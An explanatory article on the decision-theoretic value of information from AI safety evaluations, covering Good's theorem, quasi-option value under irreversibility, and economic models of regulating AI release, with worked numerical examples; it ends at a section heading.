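# The informational value of safety research that reveals an AI model's risks

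## What does it mean for safety research to have informational value?

Safety research is work to make a technology less harmful or to find out how harmful it is. For example, engineers crash cars into barriers, toxicologists give new drugs to animals, and artificial intelligence (AI) companies test whether their models could help someone carry out a cyberattack. The usual argument for this research is that it makes the technology safer. This reduction in risk is its direct effect. But research can also change what people believe about a risk, and people with more accurate beliefs may make better decisions. The gain from those better decisions is the research's informational value.

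Suppose one team trains an AI model to refuse requests for help with making a pathogen, while another team measures how much help the model could give. Unlike the training, the measurement doesn't change the model or make it less dangerous. It can help only by changing what people do next, such as whether they release the model, delay it, restrict who may use it, or send it back to be fixed. If they would have done the same thing without the measurement, it gained them nothing, however careful it was.

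*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes roughly this distinction, putting risk assessment in a separate category from research on building safer systems and research on controlling them. It also notes that better measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins, so good news can have informational value as well as bad news. Companies and governments already rely partly on model evaluations when they make highly consequential decisions about release, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

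### What there is to learn about a model

Such research reveals the model's risk profile, which is what people know about the harms a particular model could cause, how likely and how severe those harms are, and under what conditions they would arise. The conditions matter because the same model carries different risks when it runs on a company's own servers than when anyone can download it for free. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, also include the degree of confidence in the estimate. An estimated 2% chance of serious harm leaves much more to learn if somebody guessed it in a meeting than if it came from months of testing. The profile also changes over a model's life. Before any testing, a regulator may have nothing to go on except early indicators such as the training data or the planned number of users.

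Mougan and colleagues use "informational value" in a narrower sense, to mean how much readers can learn about a risk from an evaluation. They judge this by whether the evaluation is realistic, sensitive to changes in the model's performance, specific to the risk and rigorous as measurement. An evaluation could do well on all four and still have no informational value in the sense used here, because nobody's decision depended on it. If readers learn nothing from an evaluation, it cannot improve anyone's decision, so it has no informational value in either sense.

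### Putting a number on information

Decision theorists worked out how to measure the benefit of information around 1960. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer gave the general formulas in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and the engineer Ronald Howard developed the idea in "Information Value Theory" (1966), a paper that Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. The definition is a subtraction:

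value of information = expected payoff when deciding with the information − expected payoff when deciding without it

For each result the research could produce, some choice is best. The expected payoff with the information is the average payoff of these choices, weighted by the probability of each result. The expected payoff without the information is the payoff of the single choice that does best on present beliefs.

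Suppose a developer has finished a model and must either release it or hold it back. In arbitrary units, releasing a safe model gains 10, releasing a dangerous one loses 200, and holding back gives 0. If the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, releasing it has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11, so the developer does better to hold it back.

If an infallible adviser told the developer whether the model is dangerous, the answer would be "safe" nine times in ten, and the developer would release the model and gain 10. One time in ten the answer would be "dangerous", and the developer would hold the model back and gain nothing. The expected payoff would rise from 0 to 9. This increase is the value of perfect information, the most that any research into the question could be worth to this developer. Howard called the adviser a clairvoyant and compared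 the idea to the Carnot engine in thermodynamics, an ideal engine that nobody can build but that engineers use as a standard for rating real ones.

Real tests make mistakes. One might flag 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Out of 100 models like this one, 90 are safe and 10 are dangerous. The test clears 81 of the safe models and 2 of the dangerous ones. It flags the other 17, of which 8 are dangerous. A flagged model therefore has a 47% chance of being dangerous, so the developer holds it back. A cleared model has a 2.4% chance, so the developer releases it. The expected payoff is 0.81 × 10 − 0.02 × 200 = 4.1. Without the test it was 0, so the test is worth 4.1.

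The test's value of 4.1 comes entirely from the safe models it allows the developer to release, minus the harm from dangerous models that also pass. None of it comes from stopping dangerous releases, because the developer would have held the model back without the test.

At a 2% chance of danger, the developer would instead release without the test, because releasing has an expected payoff of 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 200 = 5.8. With the test, the developer releases only if the model passes, for an expected payoff of 8.02. The difference of 2.22 this time comes from stopping dangerous releases, minus the gains lost on safe models that the test flags by mistake.

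If the chance of danger before testing is 0.1%, the test is worth nothing. A flag raises that chance about eightfold, but only to 0.8%. Release breaks even when the chance of danger is 1 in 21, or about 4.8%, so the developer would release the model whether or not the test flagged it. Perfect information would still be worth 0.2, because the developer would not release a model it knew was dangerous.

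| Chance of danger | Best choice without information | Expected payoff of that choice | Value of perfect information | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Release | 9.79 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2% | Release | 5.80 | 4.00 | 2.22 |
| 4.8% | Either | 0 | 9.52 | 6.67 |
| 10% | Hold back | 0 | 9.00 | 4.10 |
| 20% | Hold back | 0 | 8.00 | 0 |

The test is most valuable when the developer is torn between releasing the model and withholding it, and its value falls as either choice becomes clearly better. It has no value if the developer's initial estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous is below about 0.6% or above about 18%, because the developer would release the model despite a flag in the first case and withhold it despite a pass in the second.

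These limits depend heavily on the size of the loss. If the loss rises from 200 to 20,000 while the chance of danger stays at 0.1%, the developer's best choice without information is to hold back, and the same test, which was worthless at the smaller loss, is worth about 5. So anyone who claims that a risk is too unlikely to be worth testing for also needs to say how severe the harm would be.

### When information is worth nothing

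The arithmetic gives three conditions for a positive value. The first is that the result can depend on whether the model is dangerous. A test that flags safe and dangerous models equally often does not change the developer's beliefs. In practice, according to Mougan and colleagues, an evaluation yields little information if every current model passes it or if it is so hard that no model makes progress on it.

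For a result to have informational value, someone with power over the decision also has to see it. Suppose the developer believes there is a 0.1% chance that the model is dangerous, while a regulator believes the chance is 10%. A report that reaches only the developer changes nothing, because the developer will release the model whatever the report finds. If the report reaches the regulator, and the regulator can block the release, it is worth 4.1 by the regulator's estimate.

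At least one possible result must also change the choice. By Raiffa and Schlaifer's definition, a result that leaves the original choice unchanged has zero value. People tend to resist this because a surprising discovery feels valuable in itself. Howard criticized the mathematical theory of information, which Claude Shannon developed for communications, because it too measures a message only by how improbable it was. If losing everything on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally improbable, news of either carries the same information in Shannon's theory.

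In Howard's example, a company bidding for a contract is unsure of its own costs, which could be anywhere between 0 and 1, and of the lowest rival bid, which could be anywhere between 0 and 2. Its best bid without further information is 5/4, with an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own costs exactly would add 1/96 to that profit, while learning the rival bid would add 27/96, doubling it. The range of uncertainty about the rival bid is only twice as wide, but the information is worth 27 times as much because the company can use it to control whether it wins the contract. Similarly, a safety researcher would ask which unknown the release decision depends on before asking which is largest.

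In Howard's example, learning both facts adds 29/96, slightly more than the combined 28/96 from learning each separately. Tests of AI models can also be worth more together than separately. Mougan and colleagues propose that evaluators start with tests that need few resources and move to more demanding ones only when the first tests give cause for concern. One of their cases is HonestCyberEval, a test of hacking ability that shows the model which stretch of code contains the flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to be a capable hacker, but success doesn't establish that a model is one.

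In the terms of the release example, that describes a test with a high catch rate and many false alarms. Suppose it catches 98% of dangerous models and also flags 40% of safe ones (these are invented figures, not measurements of HonestCyberEval). At a 10% chance of danger, this crude test is worth 5.0, more than the 4.1 of the more balanced test, because missing a dangerous model is twenty times as bad as losing a release. At 2%, it is worth nothing by itself, because a flag raises the chance of danger only to the break-even point. But if the developer follows each flag with the balanced test, and the two tests err independently, the pair is worth 2.74, compared with 2.22 for the balanced test alone, and the developer has to run the balanced test on only 41% of models.

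Which test is better depends on the decision, what the decision-maker already believes, what other tests are available and what each test costs, so no single ranking of tests holds in every case. Raiffa and Schlaifer subtract the cost of an experiment from its value to get its net gain. For AI evaluations, Mougan and colleagues count staff time, computing power and intrusion into the developer's business among the costs. At a 10% chance of danger, a testing programme that costs the developer more than 9 is not worth running, however accurate it is.

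### Good's theorem

None of the values in the table is negative, which follows from a general result. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers a rational decision-maker's expected payoff. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew 2024) adds that the evidence raises the expected payoff when the decision-maker sees some chance of a result that would make the original choice no longer the best one. The Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson had already published Good's argument in 1931, but later writers neglected it, as *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) recounts. Frank Ramsey had also worked it out before Good, in a note he never published.

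The idea of the proof is that the decision-maker can keep their original plan whatever the evidence turns out to be. They will change it only if the results make another option look better. So after every possible result, their choice is at least as good as the original plan, judged by their updated beliefs. It is therefore also at least as good on average across the possible results.

This claim is about averages, so true evidence can still mislead in a particular case. In the release example at 10%, there is a 2% chance that the test clears a dangerous model and the developer loses 200 that it would have kept by never testing. Good's result is that, before the test, the expected loss from being misled cannot exceed the expected gain from being led to a better decision.

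The theorem's conclusion is false without several assumptions, as *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* points out. The evidence must be free, the decision-maker must revise their beliefs by the rules of probability, and the choice must not change the probability of what the decision-maker is uncertain about. Releasing a model meets this last condition, because it does not make the model more likely to have been dangerous all along. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee fails in games where this condition is not met. Good's proof also covers only one decision-maker. When several developers compete and each reacts to what the others learn, information can leave all of them worse off.

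The decision-maker must also be right about how the evidence is produced. Pettigrew gives an example. A handkerchief is rose, teal or ochre, each equally likely. You may bet on teal, winning 3 if you are right and losing 2 if you are wrong. On average the bet loses a third of a unit, so you decline. The handkerchief's owner then offers a free hint. If the handkerchief is rose or teal, the owner will say "rose or teal", and if it is ochre, "teal or ochre". Both statements are true when made, but if you take either at face value, you will think teal has an even chance and accept the bet. So whatever the colour, the hint leads you to accept a bet that loses on average. Someone who knew the owner's rule would understand that "teal or ochre" always means ochre, and the hint would not harm them. For AI models, the closest parallel is a test that developers trust more than its actual catch rate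 justifies.

Some philosophers dispute the theorem by questioning whether a rational person has to maximise expected payoff. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not hold for people with imprecise beliefs, who can say only that the chance of danger lies somewhere between, for instance, 1% and 20%. Many people who have to judge new AI models are in this position. In a better-known challenge, Lara Buchak argued in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) that the risk of misleading evidence sometimes outweighs the likely gain, so it can be rational to decide without looking at the evidence.

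Buchak's theory lets people give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) set out the formula in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*. It starts with the worst possible payoff and adds each successive improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. Ordinary expected payoff uses the probability itself, but a cautious person might use its square, which shrinks the improvements and gives the worst case more weight.

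With the square, a developer facing a 10% chance of danger gives the free test a score of −200 + 0.98² × 200 + 0.81² × 10, or about −1.36. Holding back without testing scores 0, so the cautious developer prefers not to run the test. This result is fragile because it depends on the developer releasing the model after a pass, when release scores barely above zero. If the developer could commit in advance to ignoring the test, running it would not lower the developer's score.

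Philosophers still disagree about whether such caution is rational. Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs have argued that only people who maximise expected utility are rational, and Buchak replies in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that their arguments fail. In safety testing, how caution affects the value of a test depends largely on what the developer would do without it. At a 10% chance of danger, the cautious developer would withhold the model and score a certain zero, whereas testing could lead it to gamble on a release. At 2%, it would release the model anyway, so the test makes a gamble it was already going to take safer. In that case the test raises the cautious developer's score from 1.68 to 6.18, a gain about twice the 2.22 that the same test is worth to a risk-neutral developer.

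## Why does learning matter more when a choice cannot be undone?

The developer in the release example faced a single decision, but in practice it could also wait and decide later, when it might know more. A developer that holds a model back this year can still release it next year, but it can never collect all the copies of a model that anyone could download. If the developer expects to learn something before it decides, keeping the choice open has an extra value that economists call quasi-option value.

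The idea comes from the economics of land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a paper of the same year, asked when to develop natural land if nobody yet knows how much people will value it later. A government that preserves a valley now can still build on it in twenty years, but it cannot bring back a valley it has built on. An analyst who replaces the uncertain future benefits with their average, as though nobody would learn more, misses this difference. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that he and generations of other cost-benefit analysts did this.

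### A release in two periods

Suppose a developer could offer a model for two periods. A safe model produces a benefit of 10 in each period of use. A dangerous one causes a loss of 100, whether the developer releases it in the first period or the second. The chance of danger is 15%, and nobody can undo a release.

If the developer releases the model now, its expected payoff is 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 100 = 2. If it waits one period, learns whether the model is safe and releases it only if it is, the expected payoff is 0.85 × 10 = 8.5. If it waits but learns nothing, releasing the model in the second period would have an expected payoff of 8.5 − 15 = −6.5, so the developer never releases it and gets 0.

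Quasi-option value is the difference that learning makes to the payoff of waiting:

quasi-option value = expected payoff of waiting and learning − expected payoff of waiting without learning

Here it is 8.5 − 0 = 8.5. In Fisher's notation it is E[max B] − max E[B], where B is the second-period payoff of each option and E means the average. This is the value of information to a developer that has already decided to wait, so by Good's theorem it is never negative.

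A developer that ignored the prospect of learning would compare 2 with 0 and release the model, while one that expected to learn would compare 2 with 8.5 and wait. With these payoffs, the prospect of learning reverses the decision whenever the chance of danger is between about 9% and 17%. Below that range, the developer should release the model at once, even though quasi-option value is still positive. At a 5% chance of danger, releasing now is worth 14, waiting and learning is worth 9.5, and waiting without learning is worth 4.5. The quasi-option value of 5 doesn't make up for the lost period of use.

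Hanemann (1989) showed in *Information and the concept of option value* that quasi-option value also differs from what learning is worth to the developer. At 15%, the prospect of learning raises the developer's best expected payoff from 2 to 8.5, so it is worth 6.5. Quasi-option value is larger because it leaves out the option of releasing now.

The term includes "quasi" because economists already used "option value" for a different quantity, which depends on risk aversion and can be negative. Quasi-option value does not require risk aversion. The developer in the example cares only about the average outcome, and it waits because waiting improves that average. Fisher shows that the same quantity appears in the theory of business investment, where a firm that can postpone building a factory holds something like a call option on a share. The firm benefits only if it can both postpone and learn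 something in the meantime. The OECD accordingly lists uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn as the three ingredients of quasi-option value.

Releasing now becomes the better choice if the developer can reverse it. Suppose the developer learns whether the model is dangerous after one period of use and can then withdraw it, having lost only 50. Releasing now is worth 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 50 = 9.5, compared with 8.5 for waiting. It remains better as long as the loss from a dangerous model is less than about 57 by the time the developer withdraws it. A company that runs a model on its own servers is closer to this case than one that publishes the model for download, because it can switch the model off, although it cannot undo what users have already done with it.

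### When the prospect of learning does not favour caution

Arrow, Fisher and Henry established their result for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits that rise in proportion to the scale of the project. A company can usually release a model partially, such as to a few hundred testers or only to paying customers. When the choice is a matter of degree and benefits are not proportional to scale, the prospect of learning can make the best first step either larger or smaller.

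In 1980, Larry Epstein published a general test for whether the prospect of better information should make the first step smaller or larger. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) sets it out. The test depends on how the effect of a slightly larger first step on the later payoff varies with what people will believe by then. Better information spreads those later beliefs out, so that an estimated 15% chance of danger moves towards 0% or 100%. If the effect is a concave function of beliefs (its graph bends downwards), spreading the beliefs lowers its average and the first step should be smaller, while if the graph bends upwards, the first step should be larger.

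In one of Epstein's examples, a firm buys machinery before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. If workers can easily replace machines, the prospect of learning the price leads the firm to buy less machinery. If they can't, the firm buys more, because without enough machines it could not take advantage of a high price. Narain and colleagues reply that this looks like an exception only because earlier writers defined flexibility too narrowly.

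*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) studies a harder case, in which consuming a good may cause damage later and scientists are still finding out how severe the damage is. The prospect of learning favours lower consumption now if people's prudence is more than twice their risk aversion. Risk aversion is −u″/u′, where u is the utility of consumption, and measures how much people dislike a gamble. Prudence is −u‴/u″, and measures how much more they save when the future becomes riskier.

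For a common family of utility functions, risk aversion at consumption c is γ/c and prudence is (γ + 1)/c, so the condition reduces to γ < 1. Someone with γ = 0.5 should consume less while the scientists work than if no research were under way. With γ = 2 they should consume more, because people who will know the truth later can adjust to it, which reduces the need to sacrifice for them now. Economists often use values of γ above 1, so this exception is hard to dismiss.

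Narain and colleagues argue that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so learning may still favour caution when the condition fails, and that the true exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. Gollier and Treich are more doubtful. They accept that irreversibility is a reason to stay flexible, but say that the general rule "more uncertainty, more flexibility" has a weak economic basis, because uncertainty also has other effects, such as making people want to pass on more wealth.

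*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* offers a test that is easier to apply. Learning favours caution if information is worth more to someone who has kept more flexibility. In the two-period example, information is worth 8.5 to a developer that has waited and nothing to one that has made a release it cannot undo. If the developer can withdraw the model for 50, information is still worth 7.5 after release, so the developer has little reason to give up a period of use by waiting.

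Precaution can be irreversible too. The OECD points out that a policy's costs may be as hard to reverse as the harm it is meant to prevent. If a regulator makes companies build expensive facilities that have no other use, it has also committed itself before learning more about the risk, so quasi-option value counts against acting early.

### Learning that comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose quality grows faster, such as generative AI. The new technology may cause a disaster at an unpredictable time. If it does, the sectors using it suffer damage in proportion to its quality, and some of them cannot switch back. Their example is schools, which might be unable to get rid of language models even after it became clear that the models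 harmed learning.

In this economy people learn just by waiting. Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming and λ the yearly rate at which it strikes if it is. Each year without a disaster is good news, and μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). A sector should switch when

extra output now > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck after a disaster

where η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back and the loss is the discounted total over all later years. As μ falls and the new technology improves, more sectors meet the condition. The best path therefore starts slowly and typically speeds up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

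In a numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman start μ at 20% and set λ at 5% a year and η at one half, with damage between one and five times a sector's output. If the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption takes about 40 years, by which time μ is about 3%. If the new technology grows by 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60 years, because faster growth makes the eventual damage larger and makes the distant future so productive that a few years' delay matters less. This result holds only when the damage is greater than the new technology's output; when it is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

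The authors stress how uncertain these inputs are, and the result depends heavily on one of them, the assumption that the two technologies start out equally good. Switching therefore brings no gain at first. By the paper's formula, even the least risky sectors wait about 18 years at the lower growth rate and about 9 at the higher one. A technology that was already much better than the old one would justify a quicker start.

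In this model, private firms adopt the new technology too early if they bear only part of the damage. Taxes can correct this, and so can a temporary ban in the sectors where harm would be greatest. The best tax eventually falls to zero only if λ exceeds the technology's growth rate. Otherwise the potential damage grows faster than people's confidence that it won't happen.

The case for delay depends on the assumption that people learn at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. But in their model, the parameter λ is both the speed of learning and the rate at which the disaster strikes. People become more confident only as time passes without a disaster, and the model includes no research from which they could learn sooner.

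### Learning that comes from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite. If a harmful technology reaches a share x of its possible uses in the first period, people discover the harm with probability x, so if nobody uses it, they learn nothing no matter how long they wait.

The ability to abandon a technology after discovering harm favours early adoption, sometimes even by people who expect to lose from it at first. In the release example with a 25% chance of danger, suppose the developer can withdraw a dangerous model after one period, losing 50. The first period has an expected payoff of 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 50 = −5. The developer then knows whether the model is safe and continues only if it is, so the second period has an expected payoff of 7.5. Releasing the model now is worth 2.5 in total, while waiting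 would teach the developer nothing.

If nobody can undo a release, the use that reveals a danger also exposes people to it. Gans finds that releasing the model to only some users at first can then be best. In the earlier example, the chance of danger is 15%, and the loss rises to 100 in proportion to the share of users the model ever reaches. Releasing it to everyone at once is still worth 2, but releasing it to 78% of users, and then to the rest if no danger has appeared, is worth 2.7. At a 17% chance of danger, a release to everyone would lose 0.4 on average, but a release that starts with 74% of users gains 0.7. So the chance to learn from use leads a developer that would have released the model to everyone to start with fewer users, and it can lead one that would have held the model back to release it to some.

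Gans compares learning from use with what he calls lab learning, which happens whether or not anyone adopts the technology. He classes Acemoglu and Lensman's model as lab learning. In the table, an optimistic planner would adopt the technology even with no prospect of learning, and a pessimistic planner would not.

| Source of knowledge | Early adoption if users can go back | Early adoption if users cannot go back |
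|---|---|---|
| Use | Faster | Slower for an optimistic planner, faster or unchanged for a pessimistic one |
| Lab | Unchanged | Slower for an optimistic planner, unchanged for a pessimistic one |

Which row applies depends on the harm. A laboratory can find out whether a drug damages the liver, because a liver works much the same way outside a trial as in one. According to Gans, a laboratory is less good at predicting harms that depend on how people react. For example, generative AI may discourage students by making fair exams harder to set, but over time it may also give them personal tuition. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but change behaviour once everyone uses it. Testing whether a model can write working attack code seems closer to the drug trial, while forecasting how many people would use the code, and against whom, is closer to the algorithm case.

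When people learn from use, they learn only about the technology they are using. In a second paper, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), Gans imagines two competing designs, each of which might be harmful. Suppose the chance is 15% for each. If everyone uses one design and no harm appears, its chance of being harmful falls to zero while the other's stays at 15%. If half the economy uses each design and no harm appears, both chances fall to about 8%.

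Meanwhile, the leading design improves with use and becomes harder to give up. In Gans's example, the builders of nuclear submarines chose light-water reactors, which then became the usual design for power stations, although heavy-water reactors would probably have been safer. A company or government that could have reversed its choice after one year may find it much harder after ten, so learning from use can make a reversible choice irreversible.

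### Limits for a regulator that does not know what the developer will learn

A real regulator may not know whether time, use, or anything at all will reveal a danger. The developer usually learns more than the regulator and has reasons to keep that knowledge private. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) therefore look for the rule that leaves the regulator best off under the worst possible learning process.

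Their answer is a fixed fee for taking part, no further tax as development continues, and a hard quota that the developer may not exceed. In their model, the developer always wants to go at least as far as the regulator would on the same evidence, for instance because it doesn't pay for all the harm. So if the developer gets bad news and wants to stop, the regulator would want it to stop too. A tax that changed along the way could interfere with that decision, so the rule leaves the developer free to respond to what it learns until it reaches the quota.

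The quota protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, where the evidence is good enough for the developer to continue but not good enough for the public. In the two-period example, suppose the developer would bear only 25 of the 100 lost in a dangerous release. It would then prefer releasing the model to never releasing it if the chance of danger were at most 44%, while the public's limit would be 17%. Private tests that lowered the developer's estimate from 50% to 30% would therefore lead to a release that the public would be better off without. Good's theorem does not rule out better information making the outcome worse here, because the developer, who learns from the tests, does not bear most of the loss.

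Without a quota, the worst learning process is one where bad news could arrive at any time and its absence keeps the developer just optimistic enough to continue. Koh and Sanguanmoo think this pattern is natural for technologies with rare, extreme harms, because every year without a catastrophe looks reassuring. Without any regulation, the public's expected loss can then grow without limit. Under their quota rule, the worst case is that the developer learns nothing and develops up to the quota. The regulator can set the quota using what is known now, and anything the developer learns later can only improve on the guaranteed result.

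The same rule is best if the developer has to pay for information and the regulator doesn't know how much it costs. If the regulator also learns, it should adjust the quota as its own beliefs change. A regulator with no expertise has to leave the quota at its starting level, so the public gains from research that informs the regulator even when the developer already knows the answer.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning from time and learning from use in one model. The developer can increase the scale of the technology at any time but can never reduce it. Some harms become visible only after both wide use and enough time, like a side effect that takes years to develop, so neither a long pause nor a rapid release to everyone would reveal them early.

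When a choice cannot be undone, an adaptive speed limit gives the best guarantee. At each date the regulator works out how far it would take the technology itself, given what it knows, and forbids the developer to go further. The limit never falls, because nobody can undo what the developer has already done, but how quickly it rises depends on new information. The developer pays nothing if it stays below the limit. The guarantee holds whatever the developer might learn, and for any developer that underweights the harm or receives an outsized share of the gains. If such a developer goes more slowly than the limit allows, it is waiting to learn more before taking a step it cannot undo, which also benefits the public.

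Of the rules with this guarantee, only the speed limit is time-consistent, meaning that the regulator would never later have reason to replace it with another. Time consistency matters because a developer that expects the regulator to give in may act to bring that about. Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge that the result does not establish where the limits should be or how anyone would monitor them.

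They also discuss the 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. With hindsight, they think it was premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. The lack of harm is the weaker reason, because waiting can be the right choice even if it later looks like a waste. In the two-period example, waiting is right at a 15% chance of danger, although the model turns out to be safe 85% of the time. What people learned from building the systems is evidence that knowledge about AI comes partly from use.

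### Paying for research instead of waiting

People rarely learn anything about a model during a pause unless somebody runs tests, collects reports or studies similar systems. If nobody does this work, the pause is a case of waiting without learning, which was worth 0 in the two-period example, less than releasing the model immediately. Gans therefore suggests that governments that choose delay also need policies to make sure the learning takes place.

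Research can also produce the answer sooner. The table shows the developer's best choice and its expected payoff at a 15% chance of danger. The last row shows the case where research establishes the truth before the first period, and its payoff excludes the cost of the research.

| What reveals the danger | Nobody can undo a release | The developer can withdraw the model for 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Wait: 8.5 | Release now: 9.5 |
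| Use | Release in stages: 2.7 | Release now: 9.5 |
| Research before release | Release if safe: 17 | Release if safe: 17 |

If a release cannot be undone and the danger would otherwise be revealed only through use, the developer should be willing to pay up to 14.3 for this research. If time would reveal the danger anyway, the research is worth 8.5, because it saves one period of waiting. If the developer can withdraw the model, the research is worth 7.5. The developer should therefore spend more on finding out beforehand when a release is harder to undo. A company that plans to let anyone download its model has more reason to pay for tests than one that will keep the model on its own servers.

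An imperfect test is worth less, but the pattern is similar. Suppose nobody can undo a release, and the test from the release example is run before the first period. The test is worth 9.6 if people could otherwise discover the danger only by using the model, and 4.65 if they would discover it by waiting.

Research that takes a whole period is worth waiting for only if it is fairly likely to find the danger. Suppose a laboratory has a probability λ of finding the danger in a dangerous model during the first period, and never raises a false alarm. Waiting for its result is worth 15λ − 6.5, or 0 if that is negative. At λ = 40% waiting is worth nothing, because a clean result would still leave a 9.6% chance of danger, slightly too high for a release in the second period. Waiting beats a release in stages only when λ is above about 61%.

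Improving the laboratory from 20% to 40% therefore adds nothing to the payoff of waiting, while improving it from 70% to 90% adds 3. A government that accepts a pause but funds only a little research could bear all the losses from the delay and end up with a result too weak to act on. It might do better to concentrate the money on a few questions that researchers can settle during the pause.

Gans thinks better laboratory research is promising to fund because it may be the cheapest way to learn. It avoids the losses that users suffer when a company learns from them. But even an excellent laboratory would have a low λ for harms that appear only when many people use a model. A developer could therefore test for the dangers a laboratory can find, release the model first in a form it can withdraw, and pay for monitoring to detect the remaining harms while the model is still easy to withdraw.

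## What changes when the same research both reduces a risk and reveals it?

In the examples so far, research revealed a danger without changing it. Much safety research also reduces the danger it reveals. A team that looks for ways to make a model give dangerous help may fix some of the faults it finds, and the developer also learns from the team's findings how dangerous the model is. The combined value of these two effects is not simply the sum of their separate values.

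In the release example, a safe release gains 10 and a dangerous one loses 200. Suppose a research project halves the chance that the model is dangerous and also supplies the test, which catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones.

If a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, halving that chance is worth nothing by itself, because releasing the model at 5% would still lose 0.5 on average and the developer would hold it back. The test alone is worth 4.1. The test and the halving together are worth 6.55, because out of 100 such models the test now clears an average of 85.5 safe ones and 1 dangerous one, instead of 81 and 2.

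At a 2% chance, the halving alone is worth 2.1 and the test alone 2.22, but together they are worth only 2.71. The developer would release the model anyway, so testing for a danger that the project has already removed adds no value.

| Chance of danger before the project | Halving alone | Test alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |
| 2% | 2.10 | 2.22 | 2.71 |
| 4.8% | 5.00 | 6.67 | 7.83 |
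| 10% | 0 | 4.10 | 6.55 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 4.10 |

The last column minus the sum of the other two equals the test's value at the halved chance minus its value at the original chance. The test is most valuable near the break-even point of 4.8%. Halving a high chance of danger brings it closer to that point and makes the test more useful, while halving a low chance moves it further away. With these payoffs, reducing the danger and testing for it are worth more together than separately when the original chance is above about 7.7%. Below that, they are worth less together than separately, until the danger is so small that the test is worthless.

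A funder who assessed the two halves of the project separately would reject both at 20%, although together they are worth 4.1. At 2%, the funder would add 2.1 and 2.22 and overstate the project's value by more than 50%.

The result at 20% also depends on the developer knowing that the danger has halved. A developer that still believed the chance of danger was 20% would hold back even a model that passed the test, because its estimate after a pass would be 5.3%, slightly too high for release. So an improvement in safety may not affect the release decision if nobody shows how large it was.

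### An estimate that counts only the direct effect

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones works out what share of GDP a country should spend on making AI less likely to kill everyone. The country chooses its spending x for a period of about ten years, at the end of which the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. It picks the x that maximises

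u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

where y is income, u is the utility of consumption, V is the utility of the rest of people's lives and β discounts the future. The probability of extinction falls with spending:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α is how effective the spending is. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1% and φ is one half. Spending a year's GDP would then lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. With a life valued at $10 million and no weight on future generations, Jones finds that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP a year.

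In this calculation, the only effect of spending is to lower δ. Nobody learns how large the risk is, and there is no later decision, such as whether to release a model, that this knowledge could improve. The estimate therefore counts only the direct effect of spending.

Jones allows for uncertainty about the inputs by solving the model 10 million times with different values. The best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP, but it is zero in a third of the runs. Gilson (2026) reports that these are the runs in which the risk is negligible or money does little to reduce it. However, each run finds the best choice for a country that already knows all the values. The spread of results shows that the best choice depends on facts nobody has yet established, but not how much it would be worth to establish them.

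The spending figures also look too high on Jones's own assumptions. A year's GDP is about $85,000 per person. In the baseline, spending that much reduces risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million a life. Even the first dollar spent would return only about 40 cents. The model seems to measure the value of life in years of consumption but the cost of spending in ten-year periods, so the cost looks ten times too small. If both were measured in years, the best level of spending in the baseline would be zero.

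The case for spending is much stronger if the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If the risk is 10%, spending a year's GDP would reduce it by 2.5 percentage points, which would be worth $250,000 per person.

This makes it valuable to know which figure is right. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, and the country must either spend a year's GDP on reducing it or spend nothing. Ignoring discounting, spending has an expected net gain of $52,500 per person, so the country spends. If it could learn the true risk first, it would spend only in the 10% case, and its expected net gain would be $82,500 per person. Learning the true risk is therefore worth $30,000 per person, about a third of a year's GDP. This is the value of perfect information, and Jones's model includes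 none of it.

### Learning how well safety research works

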